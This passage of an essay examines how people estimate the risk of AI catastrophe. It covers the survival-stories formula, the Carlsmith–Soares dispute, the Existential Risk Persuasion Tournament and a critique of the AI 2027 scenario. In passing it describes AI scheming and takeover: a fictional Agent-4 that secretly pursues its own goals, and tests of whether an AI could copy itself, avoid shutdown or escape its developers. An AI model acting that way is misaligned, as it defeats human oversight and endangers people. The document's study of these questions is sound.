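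These are good reasons to doubt that any of the stories is certain, but they don't establish how likely catastrophe is. The paper's case for 5% assumes that a reader gives the two plateaus a combined chance of at most 80%. That leaves at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI, so the reader needs to be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the risk under 5%. Cappelen and colleagues call this a strong attitude, but someone who thinks that engineers usually make dangerous machines tolerably safe might disagree.

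### What the survival list leaves out

The formula treats the four stories as the only ways to survive, so any other way would make its result too high. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few unusual cases, such as rival AIs in a stable conflict that leaves none of them free to destroy us, and classify them under the four main stories. They also invite readers to add a category for other survival stories.

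Adding a survival story lowers the estimated risk only modestly if the story is unlikely. With four stories at 10% each, a fifth at 10% lowers the risk from 66% to 59%, while a fifth at 50% lowers it to 33%. An error in the paper happens to show the effect of a fifth story. For a pessimist who gives each of four stories a chance between 5% and 25%, the paper reports a risk between 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, and 24% is the result for five stories.

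The catch-all for unforeseen ways to survive matters most to pessimists. Soares told Carlsmith that most of his hope came from surprises he hadn't thought of. A forecaster who shares this view and multiplies only the probabilities that the named survival stories fail will leave out most of their own hope of survival.

The survival list can also make the risk look too low. Someone who gives oversight a 50% chance should be picturing a world where there was no scientific barrier, governments failed to agree on a ban, and engineers failed to align the AI. Such a world is probably badly organised, so oversight may be less likely to work too. This is the multiple-stage fallacy again, and as in Carlsmith's chain, people who don't revise the later steps enough will underestimate the risk.

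A survival story may also come true without preventing doom. Cappelen and colleagues define doom to include people losing the ability to control their own destiny. In a footnote to the preprint, they mention gradual economic disempowerment as one of several means of destruction, but don't compare how likely these are. Their alignment story requires only that AI lack the goal of destroying humanity. Obedient systems that slowly made people unnecessary would meet that condition, and people could still lose control of their future.

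### One habit and four answers

Both calculations multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong. Carlsmith's readers need reasons to expect each step towards disaster, while Cappelen and colleagues want to put the burden of proof on sceptics, who must explain how humanity survives. Soares sketched a third calculation, in which survival has several requirements. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. He gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival, but said that they weren't his real estimates.

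Suppose someone has no idea about any of the steps and answers 50% every time:

| How the argument divides the future | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Six conditions, all needed for catastrophe | 1.6% |
| Four ways to survive, any one of them enough | 6.25% |
| Three conditions, all needed for catastrophe | 12.5% |
| Three conditions, all needed for survival | 87.5% |

This person knows equally little in each row, but the answers differ by a factor of more than 50. Real forecasters know something, so the effect on them should be smaller. Breaking an outcome into more routes usually makes it seem more likely, as support theory predicts, but breaking a single route into more required steps can make it seem less likely. An author can therefore raise or lower a reader's estimate before giving any evidence.

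Carlsmith objected that Soares's three requirements aren't really requirements, because humanity might survive with less time or a less competent research culture. The objection is fair, and Soares had made the same one to Carlsmith's six premises. Each noticed missing possibilities more easily in the other's argument than in his own.

### Estimating in both directions

Soares concluded from the dispute that a forecaster should write one account of what catastrophe requires and another of what survival requires, then reconcile them. Carlsmith's report includes versions worded in terms of survival, which give about 95%. He meant them to catch the effects of wording. They only negate the same six premises, so they were bound to agree with his 5% for catastrophe. To find routes those premises leave out, a forecaster has to build the second estimate from different ones.

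To be comparable, two estimates must also cover the same period and the same kinds of risk. Carlsmith's 5% covers only power-seeking AI up to 2070, while the 6.25% in Cappelen and colleagues' *AI Survival Stories* covers thousands of years and includes terrorists who misuse AI. A steady risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 5% over 50 years and 95% over 3,000, so two people could agree on the annual risk and publish very different totals.

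Suppose a forecaster asks whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. She estimates the routes to catastrophe on one day and the routes to avoiding it on another, with a catch-all on each side, and makes sure that no future appears twice. These numbers are invented:

| Routes to catastrophe | | Routes to avoiding it | |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI seeks power and succeeds | 5% | AI stays too weak | 25% |
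| Gradual disempowerment | 3% | A ban holds | 5% |
| People misuse AI | 2% | AI has safe goals | 25% |
| | | People keep dangerous AI under control | 10% |
| Anything else | 2% | Anything else | 5% |
| Total | 12% | Total | 70% |

The two totals should add up to 100%, but they come to 82%. She could scale them both up, which would put the risk at about 15%, but as with the experts' scenarios for Canada, rescaling hides the reason for the error. She needs to find where the other 18 points belong. If she forgot some ways to avoid a catastrophe, the risk stays at 12%. If she set the probability of each step towards disaster too low, the risk could be as high as 30%. A total above 100% would also need explaining, perhaps because a vivid story led her to overestimate one side.

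She might be tempted to adjust the numbers until they match, so it would be better for different people to make the two estimates and share them only when both are finished. They could also ask whether the format had affected anyone's answers. When the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters to assess Carlsmith's report, it added a question about the multiple-stage fallacy, as Carlsmith notes in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

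If the two estimates don't add up to 100%, at least one is wrong, and the forecaster can discover this without waiting until 2070. Both could still be wrong even if they do add up to 100%. If she can't explain the 18-point gap, she should report a range of 12% to 30% and say which routes she is unsure about.

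## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Philip Tetlock helped to organise. It asked 169 people to estimate the main risks to humanity and then argue about their answers. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who had been among the most accurate people in earlier tournaments, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, other specific dangers, or extinction risk in general. Hadshar, who summarised the AI forecasts with the institute, reverses these two numbers, but also lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions. Each group had four months to point out anything important that the other had overlooked.

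### Rewards for forecasts that nobody can check

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams of only experts or only superforecasters, moved to mixed teams, and read another team's reasoning before settling on their answers. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction.

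The institute couldn't pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction in 2100, so it rewarded useful contributions instead. Its research director, Ezra Karger, told Luisa Rodriguez in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. For questions about the years after 2030, the institute also used reciprocal scoring, which gave the best scores to those who most closely predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. This was meant to encourage careful thinking, since participants had to predict the answers of careful people.

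Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in AI as Normal Technology that reciprocal scoring works only if extra effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and there is no easier way to predict what others will say. They doubt that the first condition holds for AI extinction. The tournament's published medians may now offer an easier way to predict others' answers. Reciprocal scoring also doesn't reward a participant for being the only one to think of a danger. To be rewarded, that participant has to persuade the others or win a prize for explaining it.

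The people who were best at predicting others' answers tended to give lower risks. The median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, both far below the medians for their full groups. But the experts' figure comes from only five people, and superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, which may just mean that they belong to a small community whose members often talk.

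### The estimates

These are the median estimates at the end of the tournament. The experts in the AI rows are the AI specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Everyone stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so nobody should quote these numbers as current opinion.

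The two groups were much closer on catastrophe than on extinction. Superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons causing a catastrophe at 4%, nearly twice their figure for AI, but the chance of nuclear weapons causing extinction at only 0.074%, about a fifth of their figure for AI. They thought a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

In Hadshar's figures, superforecasters' separate median estimates for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other natural causes add up to about 0.47%. They gave 1% for extinction from any cause, so the named dangers cover less than half of the total. For catastrophes, the named dangers cover about 8 of the 9 percentage points. Medians from separate questions needn't add up, and the figures for disease come from a survey after the tournament, so this doesn't prove that superforecasters reserved half their extinction estimate for unforeseen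 causes. But citing only the named risks leaves out a large part of the group's estimate for extinction.

### Four months of argument

The organisers' paper, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. Extinction caused by AI was one of the few questions on which they came closer. Between the first, private forecasts and the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%, which was still about eight times the superforecasters' figure.

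Karger puts little weight even on this change. AI safety was getting more attention at the time, which may have reassured the experts regardless of what their teammates said. People who have spent months talking to each other also don't give independent answers, so a standard statistical test will make the result look more certain than it is.

Some debates were unproductive. An expert would base a forecast on Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. In other debates, someone pointed out a key fact that a teammate had forgotten, and the teammate changed their forecast. Karger could offer only anecdotes of discussion fixing omissions in this way.

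By the end, most teams had discussed similar futures. According to Hadshar, they considered AI killing people with engineered diseases or tiny machines, attacking supply chains, or cooling the Earth enough to make it uninhabitable. Other participants replied that the logistics would be extremely hard, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. This suggests that the remaining disagreement was more about how plausible these dangers were than about dangers one side had overlooked.

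Scott Alexander offered another explanation in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). He suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months might not be enough to understand them while also discussing a dozen other questions. The institute's next project dealt only with AI.

### One in fifteen million

The institute also asked 912 college graduates its questions about extinction. When they answered in percentages, their median forecast was 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

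Researchers then surveyed the same people again, this time giving them ten examples of known probabilities and asking them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These were lower than the earlier medians by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

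The survey changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show how much each one mattered. In a follow-up, the institute removed the smallest probabilities from the list, and several people picked the smallest number still on it. They may have been using that number to mean "very unlikely." Karger compares them with Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan told an interviewer that she had to be an optimist about AI, and then gave a 15% chance that it would cause human extinction.

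Part of the trouble is that a probability of extinction has no natural limits. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal contrasts it with guessing the population of Tanzania, where even someone who knows very little can rule out a figure below ten thousand. That limits how wrong the guess can be, whereas someone estimating the risk of extinction can be wrong by a factor of a million without noticing.

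The second set of answers isn't obviously better than the first. Superforecasters put extinction from natural causes other than disease at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000, which is about 650 times the graduates' new figure for all causes combined. The "1 in X" format can also confuse readers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that some readers think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500, because 700 is the larger number, and suggests giving the same probability in more than one form.

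The percentage format should have had less influence on the experts' 3%, because most of them had thought about the subject before. Superforecasters should also be harder to sway, because they work with probabilities all the time. They also used tiny numbers without any prompting, putting AI extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million.

But the way estimates are collected can affect specialists too. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), doctors who treated cancer of the oesophagus marked their estimates on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1, and they seemed to space their marks to look neat. This problem is much milder than the one in the public survey, but even a mild version of the survey's problem would matter here. If odds and examples lowered the AI experts' estimates a thousandfold, which is far less than they lowered the graduates', 3% would become 0.003%.

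In his interview with Rodriguez, published in September 2024, Karger said that the institute hadn't yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on how to ask about unlikely events. Researchers can score such answers when they know the true frequency, as they do for deaths from lightning. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others. A year later, the institute still listed its methods for low-probability forecasts as future work.

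### How the near-term forecasts fared

The tournament had 172 questions, and by September 2025 the answers to 38 were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants had underestimated AI. Three of the questions concerned scores on standard tests for language models, and the fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the average probability that each group had given to what happened:

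| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The questions described these results, so the forecasters did not have to imagine them. They gave the results too low a probability, which is closer to Ehrlich's mistake about harvests than to the strategists' omission of smoke.

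Heavy reliance on base rates could explain this. Forecasters learn that the world usually changes slowly, and some teams argued that AI would need new breakthroughs to keep improving. But the same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 320,000 and 600,000 respectively. A general bias towards the status quo would have led them to underestimate progress here too.

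It seems more likely that people misjudged the pace of each technology, expecting AI to advance more slowly than it did and hydrogen more quickly. They might even have done better by relying more on past data. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the current trend. The questions favored these formulas somewhat, because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that barely moved. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend formula.

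The experts were less surprised by the four AI results, but those results are closely related, so they give less reason to trust the experts on extinction than four independent results would. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and how high their estimates of long-term risk were.

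A survey after the tournament suggests another reason why the speed of AI can't settle the dispute. Respondents were told to assume that someone would build AGI by 2070, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the world as much. Under that assumption, the median chance of AI extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. The superforecasters' median was therefore still lower than the experts' had been before they made the assumption. Most of the gap comes from what the two groups think powerful AI would do, and a mathematics test gives little evidence about that.

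Karger adds that a flat line and the start of an exponential curve look very similar. People who expect very different futures can make almost the same forecasts for the next few years, and in the tournament they often did.

### Twenty-two people who disagreed

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't tried to find out why they disagreed. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group were all experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Because the institute chose participants for their disagreement, their forecasts don't represent the views of superforecasters or AI experts in general.

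Participants forecast existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

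Lack of effort doesn't seem to be the explanation. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. This makes Alexander's explanation less convincing, at least for these 22 people.

Participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair with one person from each side, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or roughly 5%.

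Despite these differences, the groups made some similar forecasts. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

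The two groups also reasoned from different comparisons. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals on most continents after humans arrived. No forecasting question resolving by 2030 could show which reference class was right. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated, so a more detailed doom scenario would probably not have persuaded them.

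### Conditional trees

The institute has also developed a method called conditional trees to look for better cruxes. Experts start with a distant outcome, such as an AI catastrophe by 2100, and propose events in the next few years that would greatly change their estimate of its probability. Each event splits the future into two branches, one where it happens and one where it doesn't. On each branch, the experts estimate the risk again and look for a later event that would change their estimate further.

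METR's test provides a simple example. According to Karger, the sceptics thought there was about a 1% chance that the test would find those abilities by 2030. If it did, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%. These figures imply that they thought such a finding had a 10% chance of appearing in a world heading for catastrophe and just under a 1% chance in a world that wasn't. Bayes' rule then gives the new estimate:

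(0.001 × 0.10) / (0.001 × 0.10 + 0.999 × 0.0099) ≈ 0.01

If 2030 arrives without the finding, the estimate should fall slightly, to 0.091%. The two branches must average out to the original estimate when each counts in proportion to its probability, and they do:

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.091% ≈ 0.1%

Anyone can run this check decades before the outcome is known. It also explains why the question was of limited use to the sceptics. The finding would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, but they were almost sure it wouldn't come, and its absence would hardly reassure them. About nine-tenths of the risk they saw came from scenarios with no such finding by 2030.

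If METR does report the finding, the experts can extend the tree by asking whether an AI will escape its developers' control and stay free for a month by 2035. They might give this a 20% chance, with the risk of catastrophe rising to 4% if it happens and falling to 0.25% if it doesn't. These invented numbers again average out to 1%.

The answer to a question can change one person's forecast a lot and still do little to settle a disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a concerned forecaster who puts the risk at 25% and considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. The forecaster would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. But the concerned and sceptical groups were mostly uncertain about different things. The concerned group's best questions tended to be about whether researchers could make AI safe, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies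 and AI seeking power. News that changed one group's forecasts would therefore often leave the other's unchanged.

A tree is also limited by the events people propose for it. If humanity gradually lost power to obedient AI, METR might never find a system that resists shutdown, and a forecaster who watched only that branch would become slightly less worried every year.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

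Narayanan and Kapoor consider this tournament the most elaborate and best-run exercise of its kind, but think governments shouldn't base policy on it. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to see on a graph. These answers differ at least a hundredfold, even though the forecasters had spent months trying to persuade each other. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations, they found that the estimates of what powerful AI would do rested on the kind of speculation anyone might engage in, with no quantitative models behind them.

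They see this partly as a question of legitimacy. A government that restricts the release of AI models burdens particular people and owes them a justification they could accept, and a forecaster's hunch isn't enough.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the top of their range. These suspicions are reasonable, but the tournament doesn't show how large the effects are. The superforecasters' estimate of one in a million for 2030 suggests that they, at least, were willing to give very low probabilities.

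Karger argues that forecasts like these are worth publishing because participants in AI policy debates already assume that the risk is large enough to matter but rarely say what number they are starting from. Published estimates give them a starting point, so a critic can say whether the experts are too worried and why. He compares the forecasts to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s, which are useful partly because they show how opinion changes. He accepts that there is less evidence so far that governments benefit from subjective forecasts of world events.

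This is a good case for publishing the estimates, but it doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who want to know what would justify a costly policy. Economists can also compare expected inflation with actual inflation every year.

A stronger reply is that some decisions may not depend on who is right. The tournament asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and a hypothetical $50 billion among the risks. Despite their different estimates, both groups gave AI the largest share, with one exception. When surveyed after the tournament, superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share of the $50 billion. In the later collaboration, one participant argued that the response should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%.

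That argument works for estimates between about 0.1% and 20%, but it fails for the range in the public survey. The same graduates put the chance of extinction at 2% and at 1 in 30 million. With a world population of 8 billion, the first answer means an average of 160 million deaths and the second about 270. Until someone tries both question formats on experts, a government can't tell how much of the experts' 3% comes from what they know about AI and how much from the way the institute asked.

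## The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years of AI. In it, a company builds a superintelligence by the end of 2027, and in one of two endings the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a similar story in 2021. Most of the period that story covered is now over.

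### Kokotajlo's 2021 story

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 that followed from it, and continued this way to 2026. He wanted the most realistic detailed story he could manage, but didn't expect every detail to come true.

He posted it more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The story correctly predicted that companies would spend over $100 million to train a model, that chatbots would write "notes to self" before answering, and that groups of AI agents would check one another's work. He also predicted American restrictions on selling chips to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had asked himself what people would obviously try next with the technology they had, and that he was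 lucky to get some of the years exactly right.

His mistakes were mostly about society and industry. He expected much more AI propaganda than there seems to have been, and thought political groups would split into separate versions of the internet. He expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did. He also thought companies would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but the companies used problems in coding, mathematics and web research.

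For *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader picked out 35 predictions for the first three years and graded them:

| Year | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

This is a good record for such a detailed story. But the share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, and technical predictions did better than social ones. The reader spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027. People are also more likely to grade a story already known for holding up well, which creates a selection effect.

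Kokotajlo thinks AI 2027 was easier to write because it looks fewer years ahead, but harder because it goes through more technical revolutions. It also depends heavily on predictions about how governments and the public will react to AI, the kind of prediction that went worst in 2021.

### How the team wrote AI 2027

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, and Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean later joined him and Kokotajlo. They wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they threw it away and started again. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that the events themselves were still the team's best guess.

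In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents that speed up research on their own successors. China steals one of them. By March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and by September its latest system, Agent-4, is secretly working towards its own goals. Researchers find signs of this, someone leaks their memo to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to slow down. If the committee decides against slowing down, AI systems gradually take charge of the economy and then release a biological weapon. If it chooses to slow down, engineers switch to a safer design and people stay in control.

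The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. AI Futures Project's *About Us* says that each exercise takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players, and that most end with superintelligence. The AI does what people want in only some of the exercises, and a few have ended in a world war. The exercises probably helped the team think of how governments might respond. But every exercise starts in April 2027 with a superhuman programmer already built and stolen, so they can't show whether anyone will build one by then.

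The website includes separate forecasts of computing power, security, the goals AI might have, and how fast AI will progress. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the AI podcast AXRP, that the story's dates came from the forecast of computing power but mostly not from the timeline forecasts. Moving the main events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting too much, so the timeline forecasts were mainly there to explain the team's reasoning.

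The team wrote a second ending after finishing the catastrophic one, partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look too certain. They tried to write a version in which the world slows down long enough to be confident that AI is safe, but couldn't find one that seemed politically realistic. In the published version, people have only a few extra months and get lucky. The team couldn't easily tell whether their difficulty was evidence that a long slowdown is unlikely or whether they just hadn't thought of a realistic way for one to happen.

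### Marcus's eight lottery tickets

Gary Marcus, who saw part of a draft, called AI 2027 an effective thriller but "a work of fiction, not a work of science" in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He compared it to the Linda problem, in which added detail makes a description seem more probable. He also complained that the story offered no alternatives. It does have two endings, as noted in a footnote, but they don't fully answer his complaint. They share the same events until late 2027 and both lead to superintelligence, so neither shows what happens if progress stalls.

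He then tried to calculate how likely the story is. He supposed that it needs eight unlikely things to happen, gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous, and treated them as independent "for simplicity":

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.000000000039

This is 3.9 in 100 billion, and Marcus concluded that he was far more likely to be hit by an asteroid. The multiplication is correct, but the answer depends almost entirely on the 5%:

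| Chance of each step | Chance of all eight |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9 in 100 billion |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |

Marcus named some of the eight steps, such as making agents reliable and inventing a new kind of AI memory, but never listed them all. Readers therefore can't dispute each step or check how many have happened.

The assumption of independence matters just as much. If eight events each have a 5% chance, the probability that all of them happen could be anything from zero to 5%, depending on how they are related. AI 2027's steps are closely connected, because in the story each AI helps build the next one. Suppose there is an even chance that AI research is easy to automate. If it is, each of the eight steps has a 95% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 20% chance. Averaged over both possibilities, each step has a 57.5% chance. Multiplying eight of those averages, an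 example of the multiple-stage fallacy, gives 1.2%. The real chance of all eight is about 33%, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

Marcus was calculating the chance that the whole story "unfolds as advertised", which must be tiny. Lifland agrees that many of the details are unlikely, and recalled giving only a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI develops in the story. But a catastrophe could happen without those goals, the new kind of memory, or a biological weapon. Lifland thinks that once AI with the wrong goals runs everything, people will lose one way or another. As Morgan and Keith warned, the probability of one detailed storyline is a poor guide to the probability of its outcome. Marcus also wrote that he couldn't rule out AGI arriving within ten years, which is hard to reconcile with treating the danger as practically zero.

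Marcus's critique is stronger on how each AI gets so much smarter than the last. In the story, Agent-2 improves by training on huge amounts of data that other AIs produce. Marcus points out that this works well for mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but that nobody knows how to do it for questions such as what would happen if India and Pakistan fought a war with drones. The story depends on AI first automating AI research, much of which is coding. That research also requires good judgement about which experiments to run, and this judgement is harder to check.

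### Delays in a chain of likely steps

A story that follows the most likely next event at each step can be too fast even if every step is reasonable. Suppose a project has eight stages, each with a 70% chance of taking three months and a 30% chance of taking nine. An author who chooses the likelier length every time will write a story lasting 24 months. If delays at different stages are independent, the project has only a 6% chance of finishing that quickly. The median duration is 36 months and the average is about 38.

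People often make this mistake about their own work, and psychologists call it the planning fallacy. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported that students expected to finish their theses in about 34 days on average but took about 56. Fewer than a third finished by the date they predicted. One explanation is that people imagine the steps of the task and pay too little attention to how long similar tasks took.

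Marcus made a related argument from the history of AI, where developers had promised driverless cars by 2017 and a quick end to chatbots' false statements. That history is a good reason to expect delays, but participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made the opposite error, expecting AI to do well at mathematics much later than it did. The planning fallacy also applies most clearly to people predicting their own projects, and Kokotajlo's team wasn't building the AI. The eight-stage example doesn't depend on psychology, though, because it works whenever stages can run late by more than they can run early.

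Lifland told Filan about a similar problem. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, an author who always picks the most likely event will never include it. Yet the chance of at least one such event over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 would be about 63%. He thinks the team should probably have included more surprises, although critics would then have mocked whichever ones they chose. The lack of surprises makes the story too smooth, but not necessarily too fast, since surprises could also speed up AI progress.

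### The most likely year and the median

Many readers took the title as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median was about 2027 when they started writing but had moved later by the time they published.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and less in every other year. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen that year. Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer was 2030, three years later than in AI 2027, which he was helping to write. The team published its uncertainty in an appendix, where Marcus found that only one of three forecasters gave superhuman coding at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. He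 complained that none of this came through in the main text. That seems fair, because far more people will remember the title than read the appendix.

### The dispute over the models

The original model of when AI would automate coding relied partly on time horizons, which METR measures. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person would take, that it can complete with a given reliability. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

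d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d

If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. In June 2025 the blogger titotal objected that this happens however short the time horizon is at the start, so the assumed curve largely determined the result. Kokotajlo's team argued for the curve on the grounds that an AI able to do everything people can do would have no upper limit on its time horizon, but this doesn't show that each doubling should take 10% less time.

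Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) acknowledge in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that a graph the team had shared also contained an error. The team released a new model in December 2025. By August 2026, they were saying in AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the method based on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They had also added two other methods, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes programmers.

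A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an "automated coder" would need an uplift of 20. An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The number of doublings is then

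log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2

which takes about 21 months and leads to the spring of 2028. The result depends on numbers that are hard to measure. If uplift is really 1.2, the top of the range that METR found in a recent study, the same calculation gives the spring of 2029. METR thinks its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same answer. The agreement is only some reassurance, because he chose the estimates for all three. The team admits that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland looked at one set of results before choosing some of his numbers. Their dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, without governments slowing it down. They hadn't previously agreed on this among themselves, so some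 of the earlier disagreement about dates may have come from people forecasting different things.

### How the team graded its own story

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the story's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They calculated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the story. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
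|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (a coding test), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The best score on the coding test had been 72% at the start, so it improved by only about a fifth of the predicted amount. One of the lowest marks was for how much AI was speeding up AI research. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, a team member explained that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start, rather than because progress had been slow since.

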